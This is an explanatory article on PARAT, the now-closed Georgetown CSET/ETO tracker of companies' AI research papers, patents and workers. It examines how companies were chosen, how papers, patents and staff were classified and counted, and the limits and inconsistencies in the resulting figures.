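# PARAT, the Emerging Technology Observatory's Tracker of Companies' AI Activity

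## What PARAT was and which companies it covered

PARAT, the Private-sector AI-Related Activity Tracker, was a free website that showed how active several hundred companies were in artificial intelligence. In its final form, the main figures for each company were the number of AI research papers its staff had published, AI patents it had filed and AI workers it employed. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, built the tool and later moved it to its public data platform, the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO). ETO took the site down on 11 May 2026. The dataset behind it, the Private-Sector AI Indicators, last changed on 14 October 2025 and is still free to download.

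Papers, patents and workers are proxies, which are countable stand-ins for things nobody can measure directly. A company's paper count, for example, stands in for how much AI research it does. This works as long as the two rise and fall together, and it fails when a company does a great deal of research but keeps it private. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation* for the dataset calls all three measures "imperfect proxies".

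### No single definition of an "AI company"

Arnold, Gelles and Rahkovsky (2020) set out the idea behind PARAT in a CSET brief, *Identifying AI-Related Companies*. A policy researcher who wants to know how much foreign money flows into American AI companies must first decide which companies those are. They argued that the right list depends on the question. Someone worried about technology leaking abroad wants the companies with sensitive applications, while someone gauging the health of the whole sector would also include firms that apply well-known AI techniques to consumer products. They therefore kept several dimensions separate, including research, products, staff and reputation among experts, and left each analyst to turn a concept into a threshold, such as "employs at least three graduates of top AI programmes".

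In a trial run, a company's rank depended heavily on the measure used. Arnold and colleagues used four measures to rank the 164 companies that had hired at least two recent PhDs from top US AI programmes, a cut-off they called somewhat arbitrary. IBM came first on AI patents and thirtieth on papers at top AI conferences. Yahoo came fourth on conference papers, but the search found no AI patents for it. Apple was fifth for PhD hires but missed the top ten on every other measure.

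Other bodies decide in advance which companies count as AI companies. *Data on AI Companies* (You, Croxton and colleagues, 2025), from the research group Epoch AI, began with developers whose core business includes training their own models. The UK government's *AI Sector Study* started with 3,421 candidates, most of them found by software that reads the web, and used 217 keywords and categories to classify and filter them. Both methods produce a single list and count of AI companies, which CSET gave up. On the first home page of *PARAT*, CSET told visitors that there was "no one correct definition" and offered filters instead, so that they could select, for example, Chinese companies with at least five AI patents or listed companies that publish AI research.

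### From beta to closure

CSET had a beta version of PARAT online by August 2021. It covered papers and patents but not workers, and CSET had picked its companies for their relevance to research on AI and national security. From February to June 2022, CSET published ten short analyses that demonstrated the tool, beginning with *Exploring CSET's PARAT* (Abdulla, 2022) and ending with *Previewing PARAT 2.0* (Toney, 2022). CSET had scheduled the second version for later that year, but it came out on ETO's site on 26 June 2024, with worker counts added.

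The rebuilt tool also covered far fewer companies than the beta, which listed 1,311 in 2022. *Tracking AI-Related Activities in the Private Sector* (Makaryan, 2024) put the new total at 690, and the Emerging Technology Observatory's site, *Private-sector AI-Related Activity Tracker*, showed 691 in December 2024. Figures from the 2022 analyses therefore describe a different set of companies from the one in the archive, and combining the two would not give a valid trend.

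ETO explained the closure in *Saying goodbye to ORCA and PARAT* (ORCA was a sister tool that tracked open-source software). The upkeep of a growing collection of tools had forced the team to choose among them, and it wanted to focus on new projects and the remaining tools, such as a map of scientific research. ETO mentioned no fault in the data in the announcement, but updates to the worker counts had stopped in late 2024, during changes to the data feeds, and had not resumed.

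### What the archive contains

The program code remains on GitHub. The data are on Zenodo, a public repository for research files, under the title *CSET Private-Sector AI Indicators*, by Melot, Arnold and colleagues. Zenodo keeps successive versions. The first file, from June 2024, is 810 kilobytes, the version of 18 July 2024 is 34 megabytes, and a later one is 35.9 megabytes. Anyone citing a figure should name the version, because the main totals cover "the prior 10 years", a window that moves with each update.

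The dataset has five tables, although the overview in ETO's documentation lists only the first four below.

| Table | Contents |
|---|---|
| core | One row per company: headquarters, sector, stage, groups and subsidiaries; ten-year totals of papers and patents, with breakdowns by topic; current numbers of AI workers and of a broader group of technical staff |
| ticker | Stock-exchange symbols |
| alias | Other names for each company, with the language of each name |
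| id | The company's codes in outside databases, and search patterns for its name |
| yearly_publication_counts | Papers and, despite the table's name, patents for each year, with a flag on years whose data are incomplete |

Worker numbers have no yearly breakdown, so the files cannot show whether a company's AI staff grew.

### How companies got in

ETO and CSET hand-picked the companies PARAT covered, based on their own research priorities and requests from users. ETO identified three groups within the list. One was the full membership, as of May 2024, of the S&P 500, a stock index of about 500 large companies listed on American exchanges. The other two were "Global Big Tech", for major multinational technology companies, and "GenAI Contenders", for companies especially active in generative AI and large language models. ETO's analysts used their judgement to decide which companies belonged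 in these two groups. A company could belong to more than one group.

About 500 of the 691 companies, more than 70 percent, are in the S&P 500. Companies enter that index because they are large and trade in the United States, whether or not they do anything with AI.

Each company also has a stage, which a simple algorithm assigns from the business database Crunchbase:

- *Mature*: the company trades publicly, or has more than 1,000 employees, or last raised money in a late round (Series D or later, for example). Any one of these is enough.
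- *Growth*: it meets none of those conditions and last raised money in a middle round, Series A to C.
- *Startup*: it meets none of them and last raised money in an early round, such as seed funding.
- *Unknown*: it is private, Crunchbase has no record of its funding, and it has fewer than 1,000 employees or no employee data.

The rule does not depend on a company's age. A thirty-year-old private firm with 300 staff and one early funding round would count as a startup. Every S&P 500 company counts as mature under the first condition alone.

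### Following one company through the sources

To count a company's papers, patents and staff, CSET had to recognise the company under the different names that databases use for it. CSET's *Examining Patent Data in PARAT* gives the example of Intel, which appears as "Intel", "Intel Corp" and "Intel Corporation". Google is a harder case because it belongs to a holding company, Alphabet, which also owns the AI laboratory DeepMind.

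1. An annotator settled on one standard name for the company and collected its other names.
2. The annotator looked the company up in outside databases and recorded its code in each: the Research Organization Registry, Crunchbase, LinkedIn and PermID, a register of businesses. With Google's LinkedIn address in hand, for instance, CSET could find Google's staff without comparing names at all.
3. Some records carry only text. For these the annotator wrote a regular expression, a search pattern that matches a whole family of spellings. A pattern for Google might accept the word alone or with "Inc" or "LLC" after it. If the pattern is too tight it misses papers, and if it is too loose it picks up strangers, an obvious danger with a name like Apple.
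4. CSET decided which subsidiaries to credit to the parent company, a step known as roll-up.

The last step can change the results most. In the 2020 trial, Arnold and colleagues kept a subsidiary separate if it had started as an independent company, and merged it with its parent if it had started as a division. They therefore listed DeepMind separately, counted Google Brain, an in-house laboratory, as part of Google, and grouped everything else Alphabet owned under Alphabet. Google had 220 recent PhD hires, Alphabet 46 and DeepMind 24, and all three ranked in the top ten. Combined, they would have had 290, compared with 115 for Facebook in second place.

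The beta still listed some acquired companies separately. CSET's *Using PARAT to Rank Companies by Top AI Conference Publications*, for example, ranks LinkedIn apart from its owner, Microsoft. By December 2024 the rebuilt tool had one row called "Alphabet (including Google)". ETO believed that parent companies' totals included the output of most significant subsidiaries, either because its staff had mapped them to the parent or because the sources had already merged them. If so, DeepMind should also be counted in the Alphabet row, though it isn't in the row's name. On the measure the site used to sort companies, Alphabet led Microsoft by 11,213 to 10,706. That gap is under 5 percent, so how one productive laboratory is counted could change which company ranks first.

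There is a reasonable case for listing subsidiaries separately. Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen (2023), in *Who is leading in AI?*, kept DeepMind apart from Google because it had long operated with considerable independence. They found that DeepMind's papers drew more citations each than those from Google's other AI laboratories, a difference that a merged row would hide. Separate rows are better for studying who did the work. The archive is more useful for questions about ownership and resources, which merged rows suit. Its list of subsidiaries is not exhaustive, so a user cannot always separate a subsidiary from its parent. The list also has no dates, and papers that a firm published before its acquisition may well count for the buyer.

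### Were they AI companies?

In three 2022 analyses, CSET counted the PARAT companies that had at least one AI paper or AI patent. *"Startup" Companies in PARAT* covered startups, *"Growth" Companies in PARAT* covered growth-stage companies, and a third analysis covered mature companies.

| Stage in 2022 | Companies | With an AI paper or patent | With neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Startup | 55 | 26 (47%) | 29 |
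| Growth | 260 | 188 (72%) | 72 |
| Mature | 698 | 484 (69%) | 214 |

Another 298 of the 1,311 companies, or 23 percent, had no known stage. CSET's *Exploring the Company Stage of Development Feature in PARAT* gives the share as 13 percent, which does not match its own counts.

Among the mature companies, 293 had both papers and patents, 124 had only papers and 67 had only patents. The remaining 214, or 31 percent, did not have a single paper or patent, even though they were included in a tracker of AI activity.

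Some of the 214 companies may have bought AI systems from others and used them heavily. Some may have done research in secret, and some may have had little to do with AI and been listed because a researcher or user asked for them. Worker counts might have helped distinguish a few of these cases, but the beta did not include them. CSET had said that it identified AI companies by their research investment, patents and publications, and thought that this method favoured mature firms, which leave more data behind. That description must be incomplete, since the 214 were not added because of papers or patents.

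Inclusion in PARAT was thus weak evidence that a company was an "AI company", and absence was no better evidence that it was not. For example, in CSET's patent analysis, the State Grid Corporation of China, a state-run utility, ranked fifth for AI patents between 2010 and 2019 among all organisations that file patents, but it was not in the top five within PARAT. CSET attributed this to its limited, hand-picked list of companies. That explains only part of the difference, because Samsung was in PARAT and also dropped out of the top five. In its guide to the rebuilt tool, the Emerging Technology Observatory told users not to sort companies into "AI" and "non-AI" based on the data.

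### Why averages over all the companies mislead

The same guide warned against statistics that treat all companies in PARAT as one group, such as the average number of AI patents per company or the percentage of companies that a given firm outranks. Such figures need a clearly defined population, but PARAT's list came from many separate decisions about which companies to include.

If a company has more AI papers than 550 of the other 690, it ranks above 80 percent of them. If ETO then added 300 small firms with no papers, the company would rank above 850 of 990, or 86 percent, without publishing anything more. Comparisons between countries also depend on which companies are included. In the 2022 beta, 53 percent of the Chinese companies were at the growth stage, against 21 percent of the American ones. That could reflect a younger Chinese industry or just which Chinese companies CSET had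 looked for, and it is impossible to tell which from the data.

ETO advised users to compare companies within its built-in groups, for which the tool displayed summary statistics. This works best for the S&P 500, because an outside party chooses its members on grounds unrelated to AI and PARAT covered all of them as of May 2024. The share of S&P 500 companies with an AI patent, for example, would describe the whole index at that date. Statistics for the two analyst-chosen groups are less informative. An average over the "GenAI Contenders" describes only the companies that ETO's analysts considered contenders, and because they chose companies that were active in AI, a high average partly reflects that choice.

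Some claims don't need a representative sample. In its own analysis, the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) compared S&P 500 companies with foreign ones and found many lesser-known foreign firms, often Chinese, with at least as many AI papers and patents as major American technology corporations. Because the finding is only that many such firms exist, it doesn't depend on how ETO picked its list, and adding more companies could not make it false.

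## How AI publications were counted

PARAT's paper counts came from the Merged Academic Corpus, CSET's combined database of more than 280 million scholarly articles. The Emerging Technology Observatory explained how it credited companies with the example of a paper by two authors from Microsoft, one from the University of Texas and one from Pfizer. Such a paper might describe a neural network trained to predict which molecules would make good drugs, and might appear as a draft on the preprint server arXiv in late 2019 and in a journal in 2020. It would have to pass through several automated steps before it counted toward a company's total.

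### From an article to a company

The corpus combines five sources, including arXiv and OpenAlex, a large open catalogue of research, so the draft and journal version of a paper could appear as separate records. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) merged two records if they matched on at least two of four items: title, abstract, reference list and DOI (a publication's standard identifier). One match was enough if the year or the authors' surnames also matched. The two versions of the drug paper share a title and authors, so they would become one article, dated 2019 because ETO kept the earliest year. Merging worked less well when records had little information or gave the title in different languages, and a missed match could cause a paper to be counted twice.

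ETO recorded an author's employer separately for each article. If an author later moved from Microsoft to Pfizer, the articles they wrote at Microsoft would still count toward Microsoft's total.

If no source listed an employer for any of a paper's authors, PARAT did not credit the paper to a company. In *Identifying AI Research*, Schoeberl, Toney and Dunham (2023) measured how often affiliations were available in an earlier version of the corpus. Of the papers that their preferred method identified as AI research, 83 percent had an affiliation on record for at least one author. The figure was 98 percent for papers at top AI conferences and 72 percent for arXiv papers on all subjects. PARAT could therefore miss a larger share of papers from a company that only posted preprints than from one that published at conferences.

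### Deciding which papers are about AI

CSET sorted the articles with a classifier, a program that learns categories from labelled examples. The labels came from arXiv, where authors tag their papers by subject and editors review the tags. Dunham, Melot and Murdick (2020), in *Identifying the Development and Application of Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Text*, treated a paper as AI research if it had at least one of six tags: artificial intelligence, machine learning, computer vision, computation and language, robotics, or multiagent systems. They therefore didn't have to write their own definition of AI, and they could update the definition by retraining on new arXiv papers, whereas a list of search terms goes out of date.

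The researchers took 1.06 million arXiv papers from 2010 to 2019, about 107,000 of which had one of the six tags. They used 80 percent of the papers to train SciBERT, a language model pretrained on scientific text, to predict from a paper's title and abstract whether it had one of the tags. They kept 10 percent for a final test.

Precision is the share of papers labelled AI that really are about AI, and recall is the share of all AI papers that get the label. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, so it is high only if both are high.

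| Method, tested on arXiv papers | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET's keyword list, 2020 test | 76% | 43% | 55% |
| SciBERT classifier, 2020 | 83% | 85% | 84% |
| SPECTER classifier, 2023 | 89% | 87% | 88% |

The rebuilt PARAT used SPECTER, a later model whose training also used citations between papers. The improvement since 2020 probably comes more from newer data than from the change of model. In *AI on AI*, Toney-Wails, Schoeberl and Dunham (2024) trained both models on the same sample of arXiv papers, and SciBERT had an F1 of 87 percent and SPECTER 88 percent.

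The 2023 test set contained 234,353 papers, of which 37,136 were about AI. At 87 percent recall, the classifier missed about 4,800 of those, and at 89 percent precision, it wrongly added about 4,000 others. These errors nearly cancel, so the classifier's total was about 2 percent too low. They might not cancel for a single company, because its papers may cluster in a topic where one kind of error is common.

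These accuracy figures also apply only to arXiv, which is mostly physics, mathematics and computer science. In the test, the classifier wrongly labelled about 2 percent of the non-AI papers as AI. AI papers made up 16 percent of the test set but only about 4 percent of all scientific literature, according to an estimate cited by Toney-Wails and colleagues. If the 2 percent error rate held across all of science, more than a third of the papers labelled AI would not be about AI. The true share is probably lower, since an article on hip surgery is easier to rule out than one on statistics, but Schoeberl and colleagues could not measure it because nobody has correct labels for the whole corpus. The invented drug paper is in a field where the classifier has been tested less. Dunham and colleagues named medicine and agriculture as areas of application that arXiv did not cover and that they hoped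 to include in later work.

A different check used papers from 13 leading AI conferences, nearly all of which the classifier should accept. Schoeberl and colleagues found that it recognised 81 percent of 88,305 such papers, compared with 50 percent for keyword search. Toney-Wails and colleagues got 73 percent on a smaller set of about 50,800, with large differences between conferences:

- EMNLP (language processing): 93 percent
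- AAAI (general AI): 88 percent
- NeurIPS and ICML (machine learning): 73 and 70 percent
- SIGIR (information retrieval) and the Web Conference: 21 percent each

Some of these misses were reasonable rejections. Schoeberl and colleagues list, for example, a rejected study of Silk Road, an anonymous online marketplace, presented at the Web Conference. They also list a NeurIPS paper on optimisation algorithms, which many researchers would call machine learning. Companies that work mainly on search, recommendation or optimisation theory may therefore have had more AI research than PARAT counted.

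The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) ran the classifier only on articles from 2010 onwards with an English title or abstract, and did not label other works. Schoeberl and colleagues had recommended adding a keyword search for Chinese text, but ETO does not mention this step in its account of the AI label. ETO had also lost access to sources of Chinese journals that earlier versions of the corpus included. The language restriction and the lost sources both lower the counts for Chinese companies by an unknown amount.

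### Labels for subfields

CSET trained separate models on arXiv tags for computer vision, language processing and robotics. A paper with any of these labels automatically got the AI label. In the 2020 versions, the F1 scores were 86 percent for language processing, 84 percent for computer vision and 75 percent for robotics.

arXiv had no tag for AI safety, so ETO wrote a definition. It covered robustness, unwanted bias, explainability, value alignment (making a system's goals match human ones) and misspecification (giving a system the wrong goal). Staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and marked each as relevant or not. Other CSET researchers independently marked 256 of them and agreed with the first reader on 75 percent.

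ETO then wrote 83 rough rules, mostly matches on words, venues or dates, and used them to label thousands more articles to train the final model. The model's precision was 73 percent and its recall 80 percent. If PARAT showed 20 safety papers for a company, on average about five would be wrongly included, and the model might have missed others. Human readers also disagreed on a quarter of the articles marked by two people, so a small difference between two companies' safety counts means very little.

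*Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research* (Aiken, Dunham and colleagues, 2024) describes how CSET used a large language model (LLM), Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, to find papers on LLMs. The model summarised each abstract in one sentence, then used the summary to classify whether the work was relevant to developing LLMs. Papers that only used a chatbot for another purpose were not supposed to count. The method had 88 percent precision and 100 percent recall in the evaluation sample, and it found 58,764 papers published since 2010.

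A paper could receive the safety or LLM label only if it already had the AI label, so the safety count excludes any safety paper that the main classifier rejected. The corpus also has a label for chip design and fabrication, but PARAT's company table has no publication column for it, so the archive does not show how much chip research Nvidia or Intel published.

### Full credit and the ten-year total

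Under PARAT's full-credit rule, a company gets one whole paper if at least one author worked there, however many other authors there were. If the drug paper received the AI label, it added one paper to Pfizer's total and one to Microsoft's, even though Microsoft had two authors on it. The University of Texas is not counted in PARAT because it is not a company.

A fractional rule would divide the paper by author, giving Microsoft half and Pfizer a quarter. Full credit is simpler because it counts every paper a company contributed to and doesn't require anyone to judge who contributed most. But a company with one author among twenty gets as much credit as a company that did all the work. The companies' totals also cannot be added together, because this paper would be counted twice, once for Microsoft and once for Pfizer.

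The main figure for each company was the number of AI papers it had published over the prior ten years. This count could include papers from subsidiaries, which were combined with the parent company's. ETO also calculated the percentage of each company's papers that were about AI.

### Highly cited papers

A paper counted as highly cited if its citation count was in the 90th percentile or above among AI papers from the same year. For example, if the top tenth of AI papers from 2019 had at least 40 citations each, a paper from that year would need at least 40 to qualify. Comparing papers only with others from the same year keeps older ones from qualifying just because they have had longer to collect citations.

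About 10 percent of all AI papers count as highly cited, so a company with 50 highly cited papers out of 200 has two and a half times the usual share. The measure is unreliable for very recent papers, because most have few citations and one or two more can make a paper qualify.

### Top conferences

AI researchers often publish their best work at conferences, which review and reject papers much as journals do. PARAT counted papers at 13 of them, which CSET took from CSRankings, a ranking of computer science departments:

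- general AI: AAAI and IJCAI
- machine learning and data mining: ICML, NeurIPS and SIGKDD
- computer vision: CVPR, ECCV and ICCV
- language processing: ACL, EMNLP and NAACL
- search and the web: SIGIR and the Web Conference

In 2022, CSET used the beta to rank companies by the share of their AI papers that appeared at these conferences, which changed the order greatly.

| Company | Rank by number of AI papers | Rank by share at top conferences | Share |
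|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 89 | 1 | 92% |
| Spotify | 104 | 2 | 78% |
| Twitter | 67 | 4 | 57% |
| Microsoft | 1 | 13 | 45% |
| Google | 2 | 22 | 39% |
| Samsung | 5 | 61 | 12% |

LinkedIn's lead is based on few papers. In 2020 it had eight papers at top conferences, which made up 80 percent of its AI papers that year, while Samsung's 75 made up only 19 percent of its own. CSET had already removed 18 companies with five or fewer AI papers, all of them at top conferences, but a company with slightly more papers could still rank first with only a handful a year. A high share shows that a company published selectively, but it doesn't measure how much good research the company did.

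The classifier may have inflated some of these shares. ETO's definition of the conference count does not require a paper to have the AI label. If CSET counted conference papers without that label in 2022 but divided by the number of papers with it, the shares would be too high for companies that publish at web and search conferences, because the classifier misses most papers from those venues. LinkedIn, Spotify and Twitter are plausible examples.

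In another 2022 analysis, CSET reported 1,155 company papers at ICML in 2020, but an accompanying table shows that the conference accepted only 1,088 papers in total that year. The higher figure therefore cannot be a count of distinct accepted papers. CSET did not explain the excess. Some of it could have come from adding up the companies' totals, since giving each company full credit would count a paper by Google and Microsoft authors twice. The figure may also include workshop papers filed under the conference's name.

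PARAT may also have covered some conferences poorly. CSET found fewer company papers at CVPR and ICCV than at the general conferences, and cited their narrower focus on computer vision as a reason. But CVPR accepted 1,467 papers in 2020 alone, more than ICML did. The test set that Toney-Wails and colleagues used had only 3,381 CVPR papers in total, and 64 from ECCV. If PARAT's records were similarly incomplete, its conference counts missed papers from companies that specialise in computer vision.

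### Recent growth

To measure recent growth, ETO averaged the yearly percentage changes over the last three years with complete data. This average can differ from compound growth, the steady yearly rate that would take a company from its first count to its last. For example, a company with 40, 80, 40 and 40 AI papers in four successive years has yearly changes of +100 percent, −50 percent and 0 percent, which average about +17 percent. Its compound growth is zero because its first and last counts are the same.

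The average of yearly percentage changes exceeds the compound growth rate unless the count changes by the same percentage every year. It therefore overstates the growth of companies with erratic output. Small companies are the most affected, because going from one paper to four is a 300 percent rise. Users can instead calculate compound growth from the yearly counts in the archive.

The word "complete" matters in this definition because papers reach the corpus late. ETO's cautious rule of thumb was that the latest two years might be materially incomplete. The dataset was last updated in October 2025, so 2024 and 2025 may be incomplete, and the growth figures probably stop at about 2023. While the tool was running, later updates added the missing papers. The archive will not be updated, so its counts for those years will stay too low, and a company that began publishing in 2024 may look almost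 inactive.

### Papers as a stand-in for research

The count could include only research that companies chose to make public. ETO acknowledged that commercial research may never appear in open sources, and that it could not tell how much was missing.

A 2026 preprint by John Ioannidis, who studies research practices at Stanford University, and his colleagues gives some idea of how little many AI companies publish. Ioannidis was the first to publicly question the lack of peer-reviewed work from Theranos, a blood-testing startup that turned out to be fraudulent, and he wanted to know whether AI startups showed a similar pattern. According to *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* (许, 2026), a news report in *China Science Daily*, the team examined all 317 AI startups valued at more than $1 billion that existed between 1998 and 2025. They counted journal articles, conference papers, reviews and preprints in which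 a company researcher had a leading role. 许 describes a leading role as first or corresponding author, but an English account on the blog roughlydaily gives it as first or last author.

More than half of the companies had never led a paper. The rest had produced 2,077 papers in total, including 688 preprints. The top 5 percent of companies received over 90 percent of the citations, and OpenAI alone received nearly 40 percent. Even at OpenAI, only eight of about 4,500 staff had published five or more qualifying papers.

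PARAT would have counted somewhat more papers for the same companies, because its full-credit rule gives a startup credit for a paper even if a university led the work. The contrast with large corporations would remain. In 2020 alone, Google, Microsoft, Facebook, IBM and Samsung together had 1,780 top-conference papers in PARAT, not far below the startups' total for 28 years, although PARAT's looser counting rule accounts for part of that.

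The study cannot distinguish startups that kept their research private from those that did none. Some of the 317 may simply have built products on known methods. But there are good reasons to expect secrecy. Nur Ahmed, an AI researcher at the University of Arkansas, said that drug companies can publish a finding and still protect it with a patent, while AI companies often gain little from disclosure. Mohamed Abdalla, an AI ethicist at the University of Alberta, gave the example of Google's 2017 paper on the architecture behind today's language models. Google patented parts of the technology, but nobody paid to use them.

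A company may have reasons other than secrecy for not publishing a paper. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, said that peer review can take months or years and that many startups announce their work in blog posts and technical reports instead. Ioannidis and colleagues did not track these, and PARAT would generally have missed them too unless the company also posted them to a preprint server. Ghosh thinks what matters is whether a company releases enough code, data or model weights (the learned numbers that make a model work) for others to check and build on its results. PARAT did not measure such releases, so a powerful model released without a paper did not add to a company's publication count.

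## How AI patents and AI workers were counted

Patents can reveal work that a company never described in a paper. Thomas and Murdick (2020), in *Patents and Artificial Intelligence*, describe a patent as an exchange. The inventor explains the invention in enough detail for other specialists to follow it, and in return gets the right to stop others from using it, typically for 20 years in the United States. PARAT followed the counting method in this primer, which CSET published with the data company 1790 Analytics.

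### Patent families

PARAT counted each patent family, the set of documents that go back to the same first application, as one patent. A patent protects an invention only in the territory of the office that granted it, so a company may apply for patents on the same invention in several places. Suppose a company invents a warehouse robot that obeys spoken commands and applies in the United States, China and Japan. If each office publishes the application and two later grant a patent, there are five documents for one robot, but PARAT counts one patent. The 2020 database contained 287,532 AI patent documents but only 155,770 families, so counting documents would have nearly doubled the total and favoured companies that file in many countries.

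### Filed and granted patents

PARAT's main patent figure was the number of AI patents a company had filed over the prior ten years. A filing is a request for a patent, and an examiner then decides whether the invention is new, useful and not obvious to people in the field. The examiner often negotiates with the applicant over how much the patent should cover. A separate column counted granted patents, meaning patent families (filings for the same invention in different countries) with at least one grant. If Japan granted a patent and two other countries refused it, the family would still count as granted.

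AI inventions face an extra obstacle because patent law treats algorithms and mathematical relationships as abstract ideas, which nobody can patent. In the United States, since the *Alice* case of 2014, running such an idea on an ordinary computer has not been enough to make it patentable. The applicant has to show something more, such as that the invention makes the machine work better or helps treat a disease. A new training algorithm could therefore be important research but harder to patent than a speech-controlled robot.

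Patent filings are also hard to compare across countries. According to figures collected by Thomas and Murdick, China's patent office granted 26 percent of applications from Chinese residents in 2017 and 68 percent of those from foreigners, while the American office granted just over half from each group. Critics said Chinese subsidies and tax breaks rewarded quantity. China's overall grant rate was 45 percent in 2019, which suggests that the gap was closing. PARAT's main patent figure counted rejected applications the same as granted patents, so it could overstate the AI activity of companies with a strong incentive to file.

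Counting granted patents instead solves only part of this problem. In 2020, almost all the patents of the leading Chinese organisations were applications, many too recent to have been examined. A low number of grants could mean that the inventions are weak or that the applications are recent. Dividing the granted column by the filed column does not give a success rate either, because a patent granted in the last ten years may have been filed before that period.

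### Marking a patent as AI

CSET identified AI papers with a trained classifier but used fixed rules for patents. The rules combine keywords with classification codes, the subject categories that patent offices assign to each document. CSET and 1790 Analytics adapted both the keywords and the codes from a study by the United Nations' World Intellectual Property Organization, tightening them to get a smaller, more focused set.

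The Emerging Technology Observatory used the same method and keywords for the archived dataset, whose patent records came from 1790 Analytics, PATSTAT and The Lens. A keyword list from 2020 is unlikely to include terms that became common later, such as "large language model". Many newer patents would still qualify through their codes or older terms such as "neural network", but the method probably missed some. Thomas and Murdick did not report precision or recall for the rules, so there is no error rate to compare with the one for papers.

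A patent counted as AI need not be mainly about AI. CSET's *Artificial Intelligence Patent Clusters* grouped similar patents into clusters and used the same rules to identify the AI ones. In a cluster on predicting leaks in oil and gas wells, between a quarter and half of the patents count as AI, and the leading owners are two Chinese oil companies. CSET suggested that in clusters with a low share of AI patents, AI may be only one of several possible solutions.

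Keywords and codes also determine each patent's category labels. Thomas and Murdick sorted patents by technique (how the invention works, such as by machine learning), function (what it does, such as speech processing) and field (where it could be used, such as transportation). The archive has 10 columns for techniques and functions together and 19 for fields, which are labeled "use cases".

One patent can have several labels. The warehouse robot's patent would count under both robotics and speech processing, and probably under industry as well. On Samsung's page in PARAT, ETO listed 3,300 AI patents for personal devices and 2,213 for telecommunications. Adding those two numbers would count a smartphone patent twice if it had both labels. The semiconductor column counts only AI patents relevant to semiconductors, so it leaves out chip patents with no AI in them.

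CSET found in 2022 that personal devices, telecommunications and business were the most common fields of use for AI patents, both among PARAT's hand-picked companies and among patent filers in general. Life sciences ranked lower among the PARAT companies than among filers in general.

### Why recent years look too low

In most countries a patent application stays secret for 18 months. The dataset last changed on 14 October 2025, so an application filed after mid-April 2024 would normally still have been secret. Patent offices then take time to release their records, and data suppliers take time to collect them. PARAT's beta dated patents by the year of application, so its counts for the latest years were incomplete. When CSET plotted filings up to 2019 for the leading companies, many of the lines dropped in the final year, and CSET attributed this to late data.

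Grants come even later. In 2020, an American application took just under two years on average. In China, an applicant can wait up to three years before requesting an examination, so a grant may take more than four years.

The delay affects PARAT's growth figures most. The Emerging Technology Observatory warned that these figures used three complete years of data, typically from between three and six years in the past. Samsung's page, for example, listed 659 AI workers, the same number as in December 2024, but measured "recent" patent growth from 2016 to 2019. That measure would have shown no growth for a company that began patenting heavily after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

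### The 2022 comparison

CSET compared PARAT's leading AI patent filers with those in its full patent database, which also covered universities, state bodies and companies outside PARAT. Both rankings cover 2010 to 2019.

| Rank | Companies in PARAT | All filers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | IBM | IBM |
| 2 | Microsoft | Baidu |
| 3 | Google | Tencent |
| 4 | Ping An | Samsung |
| 5 | Baidu | State Grid Corporation of China |

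PARAT's limited selection of companies could account for State Grid's absence from the first list, but not for Samsung's.

Leaving organisations out of a ranking moves the remaining ones up but doesn't change their relative order. PARAT ranked Microsoft and Google above Baidu, but among all filers Baidu was second and neither Microsoft nor Google made the top five. At least some of these companies must therefore have had different patent counts in the two rankings.

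CSET did not publish enough detail to determine why the results differ. One likely cause is that PARAT's annotators had gathered each company's spellings and subsidiaries. If nobody did this for the full database, a company that filed under several names would have been counted as several smaller filers, which would push Microsoft and Google down among all filers. This would not explain why Samsung did worse in PARAT, where the search pattern perhaps missed some of its affiliates. The full database may also have been more up to date, since CSET was planning to refresh PARAT's patent data later that year.

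Differences between earlier and later counts also suggest that the method affects the totals. In their 2020 trial, Arnold and colleagues found 3,358 AI patent families for Samsung, 2,100 for Baidu and 6,115 for Microsoft. Two years later, PARAT ranked Baidu above Samsung. By December 2024, the Emerging Technology Observatory's counts were 4,146 for Microsoft and 7,228 for Samsung, although the 2020 and 2024 counts each covered roughly ten years. Part of the change reflects real filing and the different decade, but Arnold and colleagues had warned that totals depend on the database, the definition of an AI patent and the treatment of pending applications.

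Ten-year totals also don't show when a company built up its patents. Ping An, a Chinese insurance and banking group, came fourth in PARAT even though it had almost no AI patents from before 2017. IBM built up its total over a much longer period.

### From a LinkedIn profile to an AI worker

PARAT's worker counts came from Revelio Labs, which compiles public LinkedIn profiles and uses an algorithm to sort jobs into 1,000 standard roles. CSET then selected the relevant roles in two stages.

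The broad group, Tech Team 1, covers people who have technical skills and are reasonably likely to work with AI. The list of roles comes from *The Race for U.S. Technical Talent* (Gehlhaus, Ryseff and Corrigan, 2023), which studied how technical workers move between the armed forces, defence firms and other industries. The list includes machine learning engineers and data scientists, but also network technicians, Salesforce developers and user interface designers. CSET wanted to include people who could move into AI development as well as those already doing it.

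AI workers are a narrower group within Tech Team 1. Their role must relate directly to data science or technical research. They must also have a degree in computer science, computer engineering or electrical engineering if the job requires an undergraduate degree, or an AI-related PhD if it requires a PhD.

Ana, a hypothetical Amazon employee, lists her job title as "Applied Scientist" on her profile, along with a PhD in computer science on speech recognition.

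1. CSET finds her among Amazon's staff through the company's LinkedIn code.
2. Revelio's algorithm assigns her job to a standard role, say "Scientist".
3. That role could equally describe a chemist, so Gehlhaus and colleagues accepted it only with a PhD in computer science, computer or electrical engineering, mathematics or statistics. Ana has one and joins Tech Team 1.
4. If CSET classed "Scientist" as a research role that requires a PhD, her AI-related doctorate also makes her an AI worker.

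If Ana had left her PhD off her profile, she would have been in neither group. Such gaps are common. Only 66 percent of the 6.4 million people in the American technical sample had usable information about their college and degree.

The rules can also misclassify people with complete profiles. "Data Scientist" is on the Tech Team 1 list without any degree condition, so a data scientist with a physics degree who trains neural networks would join Tech Team 1. But that person would not count as an AI worker if the job required only an undergraduate degree. A colleague with the same title and a computer science degree would count even if she spent her time on sales charts.

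The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) describes 111 highly technical roles, plus 26 less clearly technical ones that require a technical degree. But the list it refers readers to, by Gehlhaus and colleagues, has 111 roles in total, including the 26 that require a degree (at least a bachelor's for 23 and a PhD for three). ETO may have used a longer list, but more probably it counted the 26 twice in its description, and only 85 roles qualify without a degree.

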